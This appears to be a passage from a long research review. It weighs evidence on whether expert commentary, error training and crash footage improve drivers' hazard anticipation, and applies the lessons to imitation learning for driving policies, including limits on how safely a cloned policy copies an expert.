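One fire officer sent a crew with a hose into a burning house. He hadn't considered attacking the fire from the back, but when interviewers asked about it, he explained that this would drive the fire further into the house. An expert can judge an alternative afterward even if he didn't consider it at the time. A driver who slows by habit could probably also explain why 13 m/s is too fast beside a parked van. That explanation would be useful training data, as long as nobody labels it as what the driver was thinking on the road.

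The other officer was spraying what appeared to be the source of a house fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot and quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", while Klein and colleagues suggest he noticed that this fire didn't match the ones he knew. The interview recovered the cues that may have prompted him to leave, but he had not foreseen a basement fire and so could not report having done so.

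Some cues are also hard to put into words. Klein and colleagues write that nobody can describe the spongy feel of a weakened roof, which firefighters learn to recognize by walking on sound and unsound roofs. Drivers may have similar trouble explaining why a speed feels right.

Interviews are also slow. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that analyzing one procedure took about 30 hours, and Klein and colleagues spent three to seven hours coding each incident. Nobody could interview drivers about every parked van in thousands of hours of recordings. Commentary during the drive would be quicker to collect, and language models can generate reasons for an agent's recorded actions. Either kind of explanation could be wrong, though.

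Researchers can more realistically use interviews to find out which kinds of scene experienced drivers treat as dangerous, and why. They can then build those scenes in a simulator, vary the car's speed and what is behind the van, and record collisions that no driver had imagined. They can also test the drivers' explanations. If a driver says they slowed because the van could hide a child, the researchers can replace the van with a low trailer of the same width that hides nothing. A driver who slows just as much for the trailer was probably responding to something else, such as the narrow gap.

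## Does an expert's spoken commentary teach hazard anticipation?

In *commentary driving*, people say aloud what they see, what might happen and what they will do about it, either while driving or while watching film of a drive. Unlike an interview, this takes no longer than the drive. Learners who hear or give commentaries usually do better on hazard tests soon afterwards. But much of that gain may come just from making them look for hazards, and speaking can slow the speaker's responses.

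### What a commentary adds to the record

*Commentary driver training* (Young, Crundall and Chapman, 2017) lists four things that a commentary normally covers: what the driver is doing, such as changing gear; what the driver can see, such as a pedestrian by the road; what might happen next; and how the driver intends to respond. Instructors use the method with advanced drivers and with emergency crews who drive at speed. Police have long believed that it improves hazard perception, according to *Commentary training improves responsiveness to hazards in a driving simulator* (Crundall, Andrews and colleagues, 2010). A British officer pursuing a car alone may also have to describe the chase to a control room while driving. New Zealand's licensing authority has made new drivers give a commentary during their full licence test.

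A driver passing the parked van might say:

> "Van on the left, and I can't see the pavement behind it. A child could run out. Easing off to twenty and moving out a bit. Nobody there. Back up to thirty."

These sentences supply the cue and the prediction missing from the log, and they link both to the drop in speed. They leave out whether 25 mph would have been slow enough and what to do if the driver reaches the van too fast. The driver could have added "I won't hold thirty, because I couldn't stop in time", which would have recorded a rejected option, but drivers usually aren't asked to do that.

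Real commentaries differ in how much prediction they include. Castro, Ventsislavova and colleagues (2016), in *Proactive Listening to a Training Commentary improves Hazard Prediction*, quote part of one that an Australian team had used in training. The speaker almost entirely reports where they are looking and what they see: "Scanning ahead. Looking over the crest of the hill. Car turning left." In Castro and colleagues' own commentary, a red car is trying to join a motorway, and the speaker warns that moving over to make room may be impossible because another vehicle is coming up fast behind. The Australian extract contains no such warning or explanation.

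### Gains after training

Isler, Starkey and Williamson (2009), in *Video-based road commentary training improves hazard perception of young drivers*, tested 24 drivers aged 18 or 19 and eight older, experienced ones. While watching the videos, participants clicked a mouse and named each hazard that would require action, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. They also used the mouse to keep a moving dot inside a square, which simulated steering. The young drivers identified 75.2% of the hazards and the experienced drivers 87.5%, but the young drivers made fewer tracking errors. A beep and a red frame marked every tracking error, while nothing signalled a missed hazard. The young drivers may therefore have concentrated on the task that showed them their errors, much as a beginner on the road notices a wobble in the steering but not an overlooked van.

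Eight of the young drivers then talked through 12 more clips, pointing out hazards that needed action and others that might develop. Of the remaining 16, half watched the same clips in silence and half watched muted television adverts. In a second test, the eight who had given commentaries identified 77.2% of the hazards, compared with 62.5% for the other 16.

Isler and colleagues conclude that the training brought young drivers up to the experienced level. Their scores did reach that level, but mainly because the experienced drivers, who had the same training, fell to 75.0%. The second set of clips was probably harder, but this can't be checked because no experienced drivers went without training. The comparison among young drivers is better evidence, although only eight of them had the training. The paper also gives two different averages for those eight drivers' response times after training,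 7.66 and 6.83 seconds, so its finding of faster responses is hard to rely on.

*The effects of road commentary training on novice drivers' visual search behaviour* (Cantwell, Isler and Starkey, 2013) describes a similar experiment with 20 learner drivers from two high schools. Ten compared their own commentary with an expert's on two practice clips, then commented on 12 more. The other ten only watched the 12 clips. Afterwards, the commentary group identified 84.9% of hazards and the other group identified 63.9%.

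Crundall and colleagues assessed learner drivers on a simulated route with nine hazards, taught one group commentary driving, and then compared how the two groups drove in the simulator. The trained drivers had fewer crashes, and they slowed down and braked sooner as they approached hazards. The untrained drivers behaved as if the hazards had surprised them. The training helped more with some types of hazard than with others. The speed and braking results are the most relevant to imitation learning, because driving logs record both.

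The largest of these experiments, reported by Wetton, Hill and Horswill (2013) in *Are what happens next exercises and self-generated commentaries useful additions*, compared four kinds of video training with a placebo course in 233 novice drivers. One group heard expert commentaries, and another heard them and also produced their own. A third group practised predicting what would happen after a clip cut to black, and a fourth did all three activities. All four groups responded to hazards faster than the placebo group immediately after training. The combined training helped most and prediction practice alone helped least. Producing a commentary added no significant benefit to hearing one.

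A week later, only the full package still had a significant effect. In *Further down the road*, Horswill, Hill and colleagues (2023) tested a longer course to counter this kind of forgetting, with six half-hour sessions at least a week apart. About ten weeks later, novices who took the course still predicted hazards better than an untrained group, and their scores had not dropped significantly since the first week. The course combined commentary with four other types of exercise, so the improvement can't be attributed to commentary alone.

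Castro and colleagues also tested prediction, with 121 drivers in Granada, including learners and repeat traffic offenders. The drivers answered the same three questions as in Crundall's black-screen experiments and could score up to six points a clip. One group then spent eight minutes watching the same clips run to the end with an expert's commentary, while the other took a break. On new clips, the trained group's average score rose from 2.19 to 3.05, and the other group's rose from 2.3 to 2.6.

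Learners gained least from this training. Their average rose from 1.8 to 2.3, while that of experienced drivers rose from 2.3 to 3.3. Perhaps an eight-minute commentary is most useful to people who have seen enough traffic to fill in what the speaker leaves out. But only 20 learners took part, so the study needs repeating.

### What the other group was doing

The size of a training effect depends on what the trained group is compared with. In most of these experiments, the control group had little to do, and the commentary group had several advantages besides the expert's words.

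| Experiment | What the control group did | What the commentary group had in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Isler and colleagues | Watched the clips silently, or watched adverts | A task that made them search for hazards |
| Cantwell and colleagues | Watched the clips silently | The same task, plus an expert's example |
| Castro and colleagues | Took a break | The expert's words, and the answers to the first test |
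| Wetton and colleagues | Took video training that did not focus on hazards | Guidance on finding hazards |
| Young and colleagues | Searched the same video for hazards, with the sound off | Only the expert's words |

Playing the control group the same video without sound helps rule out the possibility that seeing more hazards is enough to improve. But people who watch half an hour of silent traffic with nothing to do may stop paying attention, and they may guess that they aren't expected to improve. In the experiment by Isler and colleagues, people who watched the traffic clips silently did not do detectably better than people who watched adverts, though the groups had only eight people each. Doing better than a control group like this shows only that commentary is better than almost no training.

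Young and colleagues recruited 48 people and analyzed data from 46, who were 20 years old on average and had held a licence for two and a half years. Everyone watched a 30-minute film of a drive and pressed a key on seeing a hazard. Half heard an experienced commentary driver talking over the film, while the others watched it muted. The researchers told the muted group that the film was their only training in how to drive safely, so that they too would expect to learn something. Everyone then took three hazard tests with ten hazards each.

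Among people who stayed silent throughout the tests, those who had heard the commentary spotted more hazards in the first test than those who had not, but responded no faster. The advantage was gone in the second test, and in the third the two groups did not differ in accuracy or speed. Either the ten hazards in the first test gave the group without commentary enough practice to catch up, or the benefit of the commentary faded. Young and colleagues conclude that engaged observation is what matters, whether people listen to an expert or search in silence.

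They cite an experiment by Meir and colleagues (2014) that supports the same conclusion. Young drivers who practised pressing a button when they noticed a hazard learned more than those who took a tutorial, and combining the two was not significantly better than practice alone.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment had few participants. It had a good chance of detecting an effect as large as some earlier researchers had reported, but could easily have missed a moderate one. All the participants had held a licence for at least a year, so complete beginners might respond differently. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (2025) describes a larger trial planned in Pennsylvania, in which the control group takes an online safety course unrelated to hazards. That should make the groups' expectations similar, but it won't give them equal practice in searching.

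### The cost of talking

Half of the viewers in the 2017 experiment gave their own commentary during the first two tests while pressing the key for hazards. Those who had heard the expert and tried to copy that style missed more hazards and took about 400 milliseconds longer to respond. They did not improve in the second test. In the third test, when everyone was silent, they had no advantage from having practised commentary.

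Young, Chapman and Crundall (2014), in *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses*, had already found this effect in two experiments. In one, people giving a live commentary responded more slowly than an untrained group who watched in silence. In the other, a clipped commentary was just as harmful as the full version. Eye tracking showed that the speakers made shorter glances but first looked at the hazard about as early as the silent viewers. The delay seems to have come between seeing the hazard and responding to it.

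The careful driver, passing the van at 9 m/s, stopped 1.7 m short of the child. If the driver had reacted 400 milliseconds later, the car would have travelled 3.6 m further before braking and hit the child at about 5 m/s.

That calculation uses a figure from young people who pressed a key while watching a film. A driver giving a commentary on a real road can slow down to compensate, or stop talking when things get difficult. But skill doesn't seem to remove the problem, since Helman found in his review that speaking a commentary lowered driving performance even among police drivers. He recommends that learners comment after a situation is over, or while someone else drives.

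In the 2017 experiment, giving a commentary did not measurably worsen the performance of speakers who had watched the muted film and had only brief written or spoken instructions on what a commentary is. Young and colleagues suspect that these speakers mostly described the scene without predicting anything. An earlier experiment by Crundall and Underwood supports this, because people who only said what they were looking at responded to hazards as well as those who stayed silent.

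If that explanation is right, it is a problem for anyone collecting data, because the speech that takes the driver the least effort also leaves out the prediction. But the explanation is still a guess. The untaught speakers were told to say what might happen, and the researchers did not analyze recordings of what they said.

### Attention, prediction or a lower threshold

A learner who responds sooner after hearing a commentary may have learned where to look, learned what to expect, such as a child behind a van, or become readier to call a scene dangerous. Each change would raise scores on most hazard tests, but they would lead to different driving. A learner who had only become readier to call scenes dangerous might brake for every van, even one parked against a wall with no room for anybody behind it.

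There is some evidence that commentary changes where people look. In a study by Cantwell and colleagues, learners who had been trained concentrated their gaze on an average of 8.6 parts of the scene, compared with 6.7 for the control group. These included parked cars on roads near schools. Horswill and colleagues describe a study by Chapman and others in which novices searched more widely from side to side after training that included commentary. Three to six months later, the novices still searched more widely when they watched film, but the effect was no longer clear when they drove.

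Young and colleagues found no such widening in 2017, and people who had heard the commentary did not look at hazards any earlier. Those people did look up and down the road more, a pattern that other researchers associate with novices. The control group in this study was also searching for hazards, which may be why Young and colleagues found less of an effect than Cantwell and colleagues, whose control group only watched.

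The best evidence that people learn to predict comes from Castro and colleagues, because their viewers had to say what would happen next. But the trained viewers also found out whether their earlier answers were right. The study had no group that saw the full clips without commentary, so it can't separate the effect of the expert's words from the effect of seeing the outcomes.

Wetton and colleagues compared commentary with practice at prediction, in which viewers guessed what would follow, heard an expert's guesses and then saw the rest of the clip. Commentary worked better on a test of how fast people responded. This is not clear evidence against prediction as the main benefit, because a person who has become readier to press the button also does well on such a test.

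Commentary may work largely by lowering the threshold at which drivers call a scene hazardous. Isler and colleagues describe an experiment by Wallis and Horswill (2007) in which drivers listened to an instructor's commentary. Afterwards, these drivers called more scenes hazardous and responded faster than untrained novices, but they were no better at telling more dangerous scenes from less dangerous ones. Experienced drivers differed from untrained novices in the same way.

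The commentaries that Isler and colleagues recorded fit this account. When told to talk about hazards, the young drivers mentioned about 115 of roughly 150, and the experienced drivers about 111. The young drivers could evidently find hazards when that was their only task, so they may have needed a reason to look more than they needed information about the road. Their improvement on the later test doesn't settle the question, because Isler and colleagues discarded clicks on things that were not hazards, which let viewers click freely without penalty.

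A better experiment would play the same film with different soundtracks. In one, the speaker would only say where to look ("van on the left"). In another, the speaker would add a prediction ("a child could run out"), and in a third, the speaker would only urge caution ("be ready to slow down"). Another group would search in silence and press a key. The film would need many harmless vans as well as dangerous ones, and viewers would say what they expected to happen before the film showed them. If the prediction soundtrack helped people name hidden hazards without making them suspicious of harmless vans, the spoken prediction itself would explain the improvement.

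### Adding commentary to recorded drives

Hearing a commentary can help people improve by keeping them alert. Alertness has no clear parallel in behavior cloning, because the training procedure uses every sample in the log, including the uneventful ones. If alertness accounts for most of the human benefit, that benefit is weak evidence of how commentary would affect a trained policy.

Commentary could still help a network more than it helped the viewers in these experiments. The viewers presumably knew that a child can run out from behind a van, so they learned little when an expert pointed this out. A network trained on uneventful drives may have no example of it. The benefit depends on training that ties the words to the van in the image and to the choice of speed. A later section covers whether driving systems trained on language gain from this.

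The experiments offer firmer guidance on how to collect commentary. Expert drivers should probably stay silent when their driving will serve as the demonstration, because talking may make them brake late, and a policy trained to copy them will copy that too. A second expert in the passenger seat could give the commentary, as long as the data label the predictions as the passenger's.

The driver could instead comment on a replay soon after the drive. The driver may misremember the drive, though, and hindsight may also affect the commentary, because a driver who knows that nobody was behind the van may not think to mention that someone could have been. Pausing the replay before the car reaches the van, as Castro and colleagues did with their test clips, would make the driver state a prediction before seeing the outcome again.

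Live speech also lags behind the hazard. Saying that a child could run out takes a second or two, and at 13 m/s the car covers 13 to 26 m in that time. If software attaches the words to the frames recorded while the driver was speaking, the warning may label frames that show an empty road beyond the van. It would be safer to attach the words from the moment the van came into view.

Finally, collectors should ask drivers which options they rejected and why, and which scenes looked risky but weren't, because commentators rarely volunteer either. An example of such a scene is a van with clear space visible beneath it and no feet on the other side. A commentary that mentions vans only when the driver slows for them could teach a policy to slow for every van.

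## Does showing errors and crashes make learners safer?

A commentary describes a danger that usually never appears. Trainers can also show what happens when it does, by letting learners make mistakes in a simulator or by playing film of real crashes. The parked van's log doesn't include the case where the driver passes at 13 m/s and a child steps out, and either method could supply it. Hazard training raises scores on hazard tests, and a few trials suggest that it changes how people drive. The evidence that it prevents crashes is much weaker, perhaps because a driver can foresee a danger and still not slow down.

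### Making mistakes and watching them

In the first of two experiments in *Learning from errors in a driving simulation*, Ivancic and Hesketh (2000) had some people drive a simulated route designed to cause errors and others drive a route that was not. Afterwards, the people who had made errors drove better in situations like those in the training and used better strategies in an unfamiliar one. They also finished training less confident in their driving.

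In the second experiment, people watched a video of somebody else driving. Seeing the driver make errors gave them at most a slight advantage over seeing faultless driving, and only in situations like those in the video. Their confidence didn't change. The results suggest that making an error teaches more than watching one, although separate experiments tested the two methods.

Other researchers have found more benefit in studying someone else's mistakes. For *Using "War Stories" to Train for Adaptive Performance* (2006), Joung, Hesketh and Neal gave firefighters one of two versions of case stories. In one, the officers made errors with serious consequences, and in the other, they handled the incidents without error. They found some evidence that the error stories prepared firefighters better for new incidents.

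Bad examples also seem to help in ordinary jobs. Taylor, Russ-Eft and Chan (2005), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Behavior Modeling Training*, pooled 117 studies of courses in which trainees watch someone demonstrate a skill and then practise it. Trainees applied more of what they had learned at work when the course mixed good and bad examples. But the courses that did this may have differed from the others in other ways too.

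An experiment by Selbing, Lindström and Olsson (2014), *Demonstrator Skill Modulates Observational Aversive Learning*, comes closest to the problem of learning from a log. People repeatedly chose between two options, trying to avoid electric shocks. Some could watch another person who either learned the same task quickly or chose at random. When people saw only the other person's choices, they benefited only if that person was skilled, but when they also saw which choices led to shocks, they benefited either way.

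Like the people in the experiment who saw only choices, a policy trained on a log of uneventful driving depends on the driver's skill. An observer who sees consequences can also learn from a bad driver. However, shocks in the experiment were common enough to learn from in one session, whereas dangerous events on the road, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, are rare.

### A hundred crashes on film

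A collection of crash clips avoids this problem by leaving out the uneventful passes. In *An online hazard perception training course reduces heavy braking, speeding, and over-revving*, Horswill, Hill and colleagues (2022) point out that learners almost never experience crashes during ordinary lessons, although the lessons are meant to prevent them. Their six-week online course included over a hundred clips of real crashes.

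The researchers fitted novice drivers' cars with GPS trackers and with dashcams that recorded sudden forces. They monitored everyone for a month, gave the course to a randomly chosen half, and then monitored everyone for two more months. Drivers who took the course did less heavy braking, speeding and over-revving.

This is good evidence that the course changed everyday driving, because the measurements didn't depend on what drivers remembered or chose to report. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the crash clips, which were only one part of the course. The over-revving result is odd, since anticipating hazards has little to do with engine speed. Perhaps the course made people drive more gently in general. The crash clips could have done this by frightening drivers, but drivers could also have been gentler because they knew that the researchers who had just taught them about safety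 were recording their driving.

In their later study of what appears to be the same course, Horswill and colleagues found no sign that it made drivers more confident. This is reassuring because overconfident drivers might take more risks.

### Crashes after an eight-minute course

Few researchers have checked whether hazard training prevents crashes. NHTSA describes a 2015 review of 19 studies of drivers under 21. Training improved hazard skills in all of them, but none measured crashes.

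The best-known trial that counted crashes tested Risk Awareness and Perception Training, or RAPT, a computer course on latent hazards. Trainees view photographs taken every few seconds from a moving car and click where they would look. In one sequence, cars in the left lane hide part of a pedestrian crossing, so trainees should click just in front of the leading car. A trainee who misses that spot repeats the sequence. After a second miss, a red oval marks the spot and text explains the danger. Trainees therefore learn from their own errors, but these errors are misplaced clicks rather than collisions.

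Earlier studies had shown that the training carried over to real roads, where trained novices looked at the hazards correctly 64% of the time, compared with 37% for untrained novices. Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, then tested whether the training reduced crashes. They recruited 5,251 people aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test at six California licensing offices. Each office offered the full training one week and only its opening test the next. The assignment wasn't strictly random, but it produced similar groups.

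Trainees found an average of 2.0 of the nine hazards before the training, which took about eight minutes, and 6.8 afterwards. Some of the improvement may have come from taking the same test twice, which the untrained group did not do.

Over the next year, the trained group had 8.2 crashes per 100 drivers and the untrained group had 8.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trained men had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained men, a statistically significant difference. Trained women had 10.7% more crashes than untrained women, but this difference was not statistically significant.

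| Crashes per 100 drivers in the first year | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 16 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Men aged 17 | 12.9 | 7.4 |
| Men aged 18 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Women aged 16 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Women aged 17 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Women aged 18 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

The researchers had planned to compare men and women, rather than searching the data afterward for a group that benefited. But the men's result amounts to roughly 110 crashes instead of 150, and the youngest men showed no benefit. The difference between the training's effects on men and women was only just statistically significant. Training had no detectable effect on traffic violations or on how soon drivers had their first crash.

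Better hazard skill doesn't explain the pattern well either. Men and women both improved by 4.8 hazards, so if finding more hazards prevented crashes among men, it should have prevented some among women too. Test scores also had no correlation with crashes in this study, the Californian one mentioned earlier. Chance may account for much of the difference between men and women.

### Waiting for a replication

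NHTSA, which funded the California trial, planned a larger one that would recruit 10,000 new drivers in two states, randomly assign them to RAPT or a video about vehicle maintenance, and check their crash records for six months. The project's official record, *Hazard Perception and Distracted Driving Training Intervention for Teens*, gives a start date of August 2017 and an expected completion date of December 2024. It still lists the project as active, and NHTSA does not appear to have published any results.

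In December 2025, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) announced another simulator study of hazard training. The supporting document, NHTSA's *Factors That Influence Effectiveness of Hazard Anticipation and Attention Maintenance Training*, states that nobody has replicated the evidence of a special benefit for men, and that only one hazard training program has been shown to reduce crashes.

The planned replication might not have settled the question even if NHTSA had completed it. It would have followed about twice as many drivers as the California trial for half as long, so it would have recorded roughly the same number of crashes.

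Researchers in Washington State have since tested hazard scenarios from RAPT in a randomized trial of 1,512 teenage learners. According to the National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025), the trained group's average score rose from 40% to 63%, and the improvement remained 65 days later. A phone app also recorded 17 fewer distraction events per 100 miles in the trained group than in the control group. The app measured speeding and hard braking too, but the summary of results mentions no improvement in either.

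The trial didn't include crash records. The National Academies also acknowledge that only about two-thirds of the learners installed the app and that some may have learned the test itself, because its questions never changed.

Researchers are running a replication with crash data in Delaware, where high schools are adding hazard training to their driving courses. One aim is to find out why women in California did not benefit. The researchers plan to collect crash data until May 2027 and report results that December, according to the Delaware Department of Education's *Evaluation of a Co-Designed Implementation and Replication Study of Hazard Perception Training* (2026).

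### A course few people took

Britain's *Driver2020* trial (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether offering learners a voluntary course would reduce collisions. It randomly assigned learners aged 17 to 24 to a control group or to one of three programs, one of which was an online hazard course with three modules of about 35 minutes each.

Only 11% of the 3,851 people offered the hazard course completed a module, and 42 completed all three. The pandemic also stopped many learners from taking their driving test in time. The researchers wanted data from 2,036 drivers in each group but got it from 769 in the hazard group and 925 in the control group. They found no significant difference between the groups in how many collisions drivers reported in their first year.

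Weekley and colleagues say this isn't surprising given the low take-up, comparing the course to a perfect cure that only 1% of patients take. But the 11% figure includes many people who never passed their test or never answered a later survey. Among the 769 drivers in the collision analysis, about 28% had completed at least one module.

If the course had prevented a fifth of those people's collisions, the hazard group as a whole would have had about 6% fewer. The researchers estimated a difference of about that size between the groups using a statistical model, but by a rough calculation the margin of error runs from a quarter fewer collisions to a fifth more. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that offering the course makes roads safer, but it can't rule out a useful benefit for people who take it.

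The researchers looked at other signs of safety for those people. People who had completed a module needed an average of 1.19 attempts to pass the theory test, which includes Britain's hazard perception test, compared with 1.37 for similar people in the control group. The two groups reported about the same number of near misses.

The trained drivers also reported less speeding at first. The report's executive summary states this too but swaps the two scores, so the trained drivers appear to speed more. The detailed results give the correct figures.

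| Self-reported speeding (0 = never, 100 = all the time) | Control group | Completed a module |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 after passing the test | 14.3 | 11.4 |
| Months 4–6 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| Months 7–12 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

The difference disappeared by the end of the year, and it was not significant when averaged over the whole year. The training may not have caused it. People who volunteer for a safety course may be more careful to begin with, and the researchers could match the two groups only on characteristics such as age, education and neighborhood deprivation.

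### Virtual crashes in Dutch driving schools

*Training for the unexpected* (Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes, 2026), a Dutch study, used records from 2,372 people who took simulator lessons between 2008 and 2023. Some of them had about four hours of hazard training. They first practised where to look, with immediate feedback on their errors. Then they drove through scenarios that contained latent hazards and could end in a virtual crash.

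In a simulated test, the trained learners looked around better at intersections. They also needed fewer hours of on-road lessons and were more likely to pass the driving exam on the first attempt. But once they were driving alone, they reported about as many violations, errors and accidents as the control group, both in their first year after licensing and in their most recent year.

Kuipers and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random. The control group had used simulators that lacked the hazard training, in some cases because it did not exist yet. The groups may therefore also have differed in when and where they learned to drive. The results after licensing also depend on drivers' memories and on a questionnaire that nobody had independently validated.

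Kuipers works for Green Dino, the company that makes the simulators and supplied the data. That is a reason for caution about the benefits reported during lessons. It is less of a reason to doubt the finding of no benefit afterwards, because the company is unlikely to have wanted that result.

To explain why the benefits ended, the researchers use a distinction made by the Dutch psychologist Willem Vlakveld. *Hazard awareness* is the skill of detecting and anticipating particular dangers, which people can learn through training. *Risk awareness* is a general, largely unconscious tendency to keep safety margins, and it depends on emotion and motivation. For example, hazard awareness helps a driver recognize that a child could be behind a van, and risk awareness makes the driver willing to slow down in case there is one.

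Green Dino had hoped that virtual crashes would affect emotion and motivation as well as skill. Any such effect doesn't seem to have lasted. Characteristics such as sex, age at licensing and confidence in one's own driving predicted later behavior better than the training did. This fits the distinction, but another possible explanation is that drivers' attitude to risk never changed and they forgot what they had learned about hazards.

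### How skill can improve without fewer crashes

Training almost certainly improves scores on hazard tests. Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education*, reviewed 57 papers and found a large average effect for drivers of 0.78 standard deviations, which would put the average trained driver's score above those of about 78% of untrained drivers. Results varied widely between studies, and the researchers say it remains unclear whether the improvement lasts or carries over to real driving.

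Some courses may be too short to prevent crashes, and people may skip the longer ones. Helman and Weekley (2024), summarizing all five programs in the Driver2020 project, report that between 3% and 16% of people took up the program they were offered. In interviews, participants said they valued programs that would help them get a licence. A compulsory course would reach more people, but more training doesn't always produce better results. Prabhakharan and colleagues found that single sessions improved hazard skills more consistently than repeated ones, and in the Netherlands, four hours of training made no clear difference to crashes.

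Drivers may also lose the skill before it can prevent many crashes. The improvement persisted in the follow-up tests by Horswill and colleagues and in Washington State, but both took place after only nine or ten weeks, while trials usually count crashes over a year.

Even a lasting benefit would be hard to detect. Thomas and colleagues cite an analysis of police reports in which poor visual scanning was a main cause of 44% of young drivers' crashes. If a course prevented a quarter of those, their total crashes would fall by about 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction at California's crash rate, a trial would need about 14,000 drivers in each group. The California trial had about 2,600.

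Finally, drivers may see the danger and accept the risk. The 2025 NHTSA document cites a study whose title states that training works only on careful drivers. Some drivers may use a new skill to go faster. If training cut the careful driver's reaction time from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds, that driver could pass the parked van at 10.1 m/s instead of 9 m/s and still stop in the same distance, arriving slightly sooner but no safer than before.

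Weekley and colleagues write that some courses that teach drivers to recover from skids are thought to have encouraged risk-taking, because drivers trusted skills that soon faded. Hazard training may be less likely to do this, since Horswill and colleagues found no increase in confidence. In Ivancic and Hesketh's first experiment, making errors in a simulator reduced confidence.

Training can sometimes change drivers' willingness to keep safe margins as well as their skill at noticing hazards. The course with crash clips reduced speeding for at least two months, but nobody has shown that such a change lasts long enough to prevent crashes. Low take-up and too few drivers are enough to explain why Driver2020 found no clear result. In the Dutch study, where people did complete the training, it's plausible that the effects faded or that attitudes to risk never changed.

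A driving system could have either of these problems without the other. It might learn from crash data that a child can emerge from behind a van, but not how much to slow down for something so rare. Crash data alone could mislead it about this, because the child appears every time. Records of careful drivers help even though nothing goes wrong in them, because they show how much those drivers slowed down for vans that hid nobody.

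## When does copying a safe expert produce a safe policy?

A policy will crash as often as the driver it copies if it has the same information as the driver and chooses every action with the same probability in every situation, and if other road users react to it as they would to the driver. Under these conditions, the policy doesn't need to represent why the driver slows for parked vans.

No policy trained on a limited number of recordings matches the expert exactly. Because experts crash so rarely, a policy can be very close to the expert by most measures and still crash thousands of times as often.

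### What "nearly the same" allows

A common measure of closeness is the *total variation distance*. Take any event that could happen on a trip, such as a crash or a left turn, and compare its probability when the expert drives with its probability when the learner drives. The total variation distance is the largest difference for any event A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

Here P gives the probabilities for the expert's trips and Q those for the learner's. If the distance between P and Q is at most 1%, the learner's chance of crashing can exceed the expert's by up to one percentage point. So if the expert crashes once in a million trips, the learner could crash about 10,000 times in a million. It could do this by driving exactly like the expert on 99 trips out of 100 and crashing on the other one.

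This learner gives each of the expert's safe trips 99% of the probability that the expert does, which adds only 0.01 to the behavior cloning loss for a whole trip.

A limit on the ratio of the probabilities would give much better protection. If no event were more than twice as likely with the learner driving as with the expert, the learner would crash at most twice in a million trips. It would also never do anything that the expert had no chance of doing.

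### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that limits this ratio at each step by sometimes handing the decision to the expert. It starts with many candidate models of the expert and gives more weight to those that predict the expert's choices well. At each step, it uses only the models with substantial weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands the decision to the expert with the remaining probability.

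Suppose the imitator has learned from a driver who slowed for parked vans on narrow roads. One model attributes the slowing to the vans and another to the narrow roads. The imitator now comes to a van on a wide road:

| | Slow down | Hold speed | Ask the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: the driver slows for vans | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model B: the driver slows on narrow roads | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| Imitator | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

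If model A is right, the expert would hold speed with probability 0.1. The imitator holds speed on its own with probability 0.1. It asks the expert with probability 0.6, and the expert then holds speed with probability 0.1, which adds 0.06. The total is 0.16, or 1.6 times the expert's own probability. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ, any action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the expert in control, as long as the correct model is among those the imitator consults.

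Over a whole trip, these factors multiply. With 1,000 decisions and a 0.1% chance of asking at each, an event could become up to 2.7 times as likely. With a 1% chance of asking, it could become up to about 21,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks less often over time, but acknowledge that they don't prove a good limit on the ratio for a whole run.

The limit they do prove is very loose. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps with two possible actions, the correct model starts with 10% of the weight, and α, the weight a model must have to be consulted, is set to 0.001. If an event happens once in a million runs with the expert in control, the formula gives an upper limit of about six trillion on its probability with the imitator in control. This guarantees nothing, since no probability can exceed 1.

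The imitator may also stop consulting the correct model, a case the guarantee doesn't cover. The probability of this is at most α divided by the correct model's starting weight, or 1% in the example. A gap of that size made the total variation limit so weak. Lowering α shrinks the gap but raises the limit on how often the imitator asks for help, which grows with the cube of 1/α.

The imitator did much better in a toy simulation than these limits suggest. It chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, each of whom would leave if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, no client left, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation.

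A car often can't wait for an answer the way a travel agent can. At 13 m/s it covers 12 m in less than a second, so the expert would have to be watching already. The method also assumes that one of the candidate models describes the expert correctly, which is hard to guarantee for a human driver. For driving, its most useful feature may be treating disagreement between plausible explanations as a reason to get help.

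### Situations missing from the recordings

Behavior cloning has no such fallback. The policy outputs an action in every situation, including those that no recording covers.

If a situation comes up once in 10,000 trips, the chance that none of 10,000 recorded trips includes it is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. With 30,000 trips, the chance falls to 5%. Even then, the recordings might contain only one or two examples, which a network could easily fail to learn from.

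One situation missing from the recorded trips adds little risk because the policy will rarely meet it. But roads have many kinds of rare situations. If there are 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10,000 trips, then 10,000 recorded trips will miss about 368 of them. The policy will meet one of the missing kinds on nearly 4% of its trips.

Statisticians call this 4% the *missing mass*, the total probability of everything absent from a sample. The *Supplement for "Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning"* uses it to analyze a learner that copies a consistent expert perfectly wherever it has an example, so all of its errors come from situations it has never seen. The average missing mass is at most 4/9 times the number of possible situations divided by the number of recordings, or 4.4% in this example.

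That analysis treats every situation as unrelated, but a network can generalize. A policy that has learned to slow for vans may also slow for a horse trailer it has never seen. Missing mass therefore measures how often a policy has to generalize, not how often it fails. The recordings can't be used to check whether it generalizes correctly, because they contain no examples of the unseen situations.

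### How small mistakes build up

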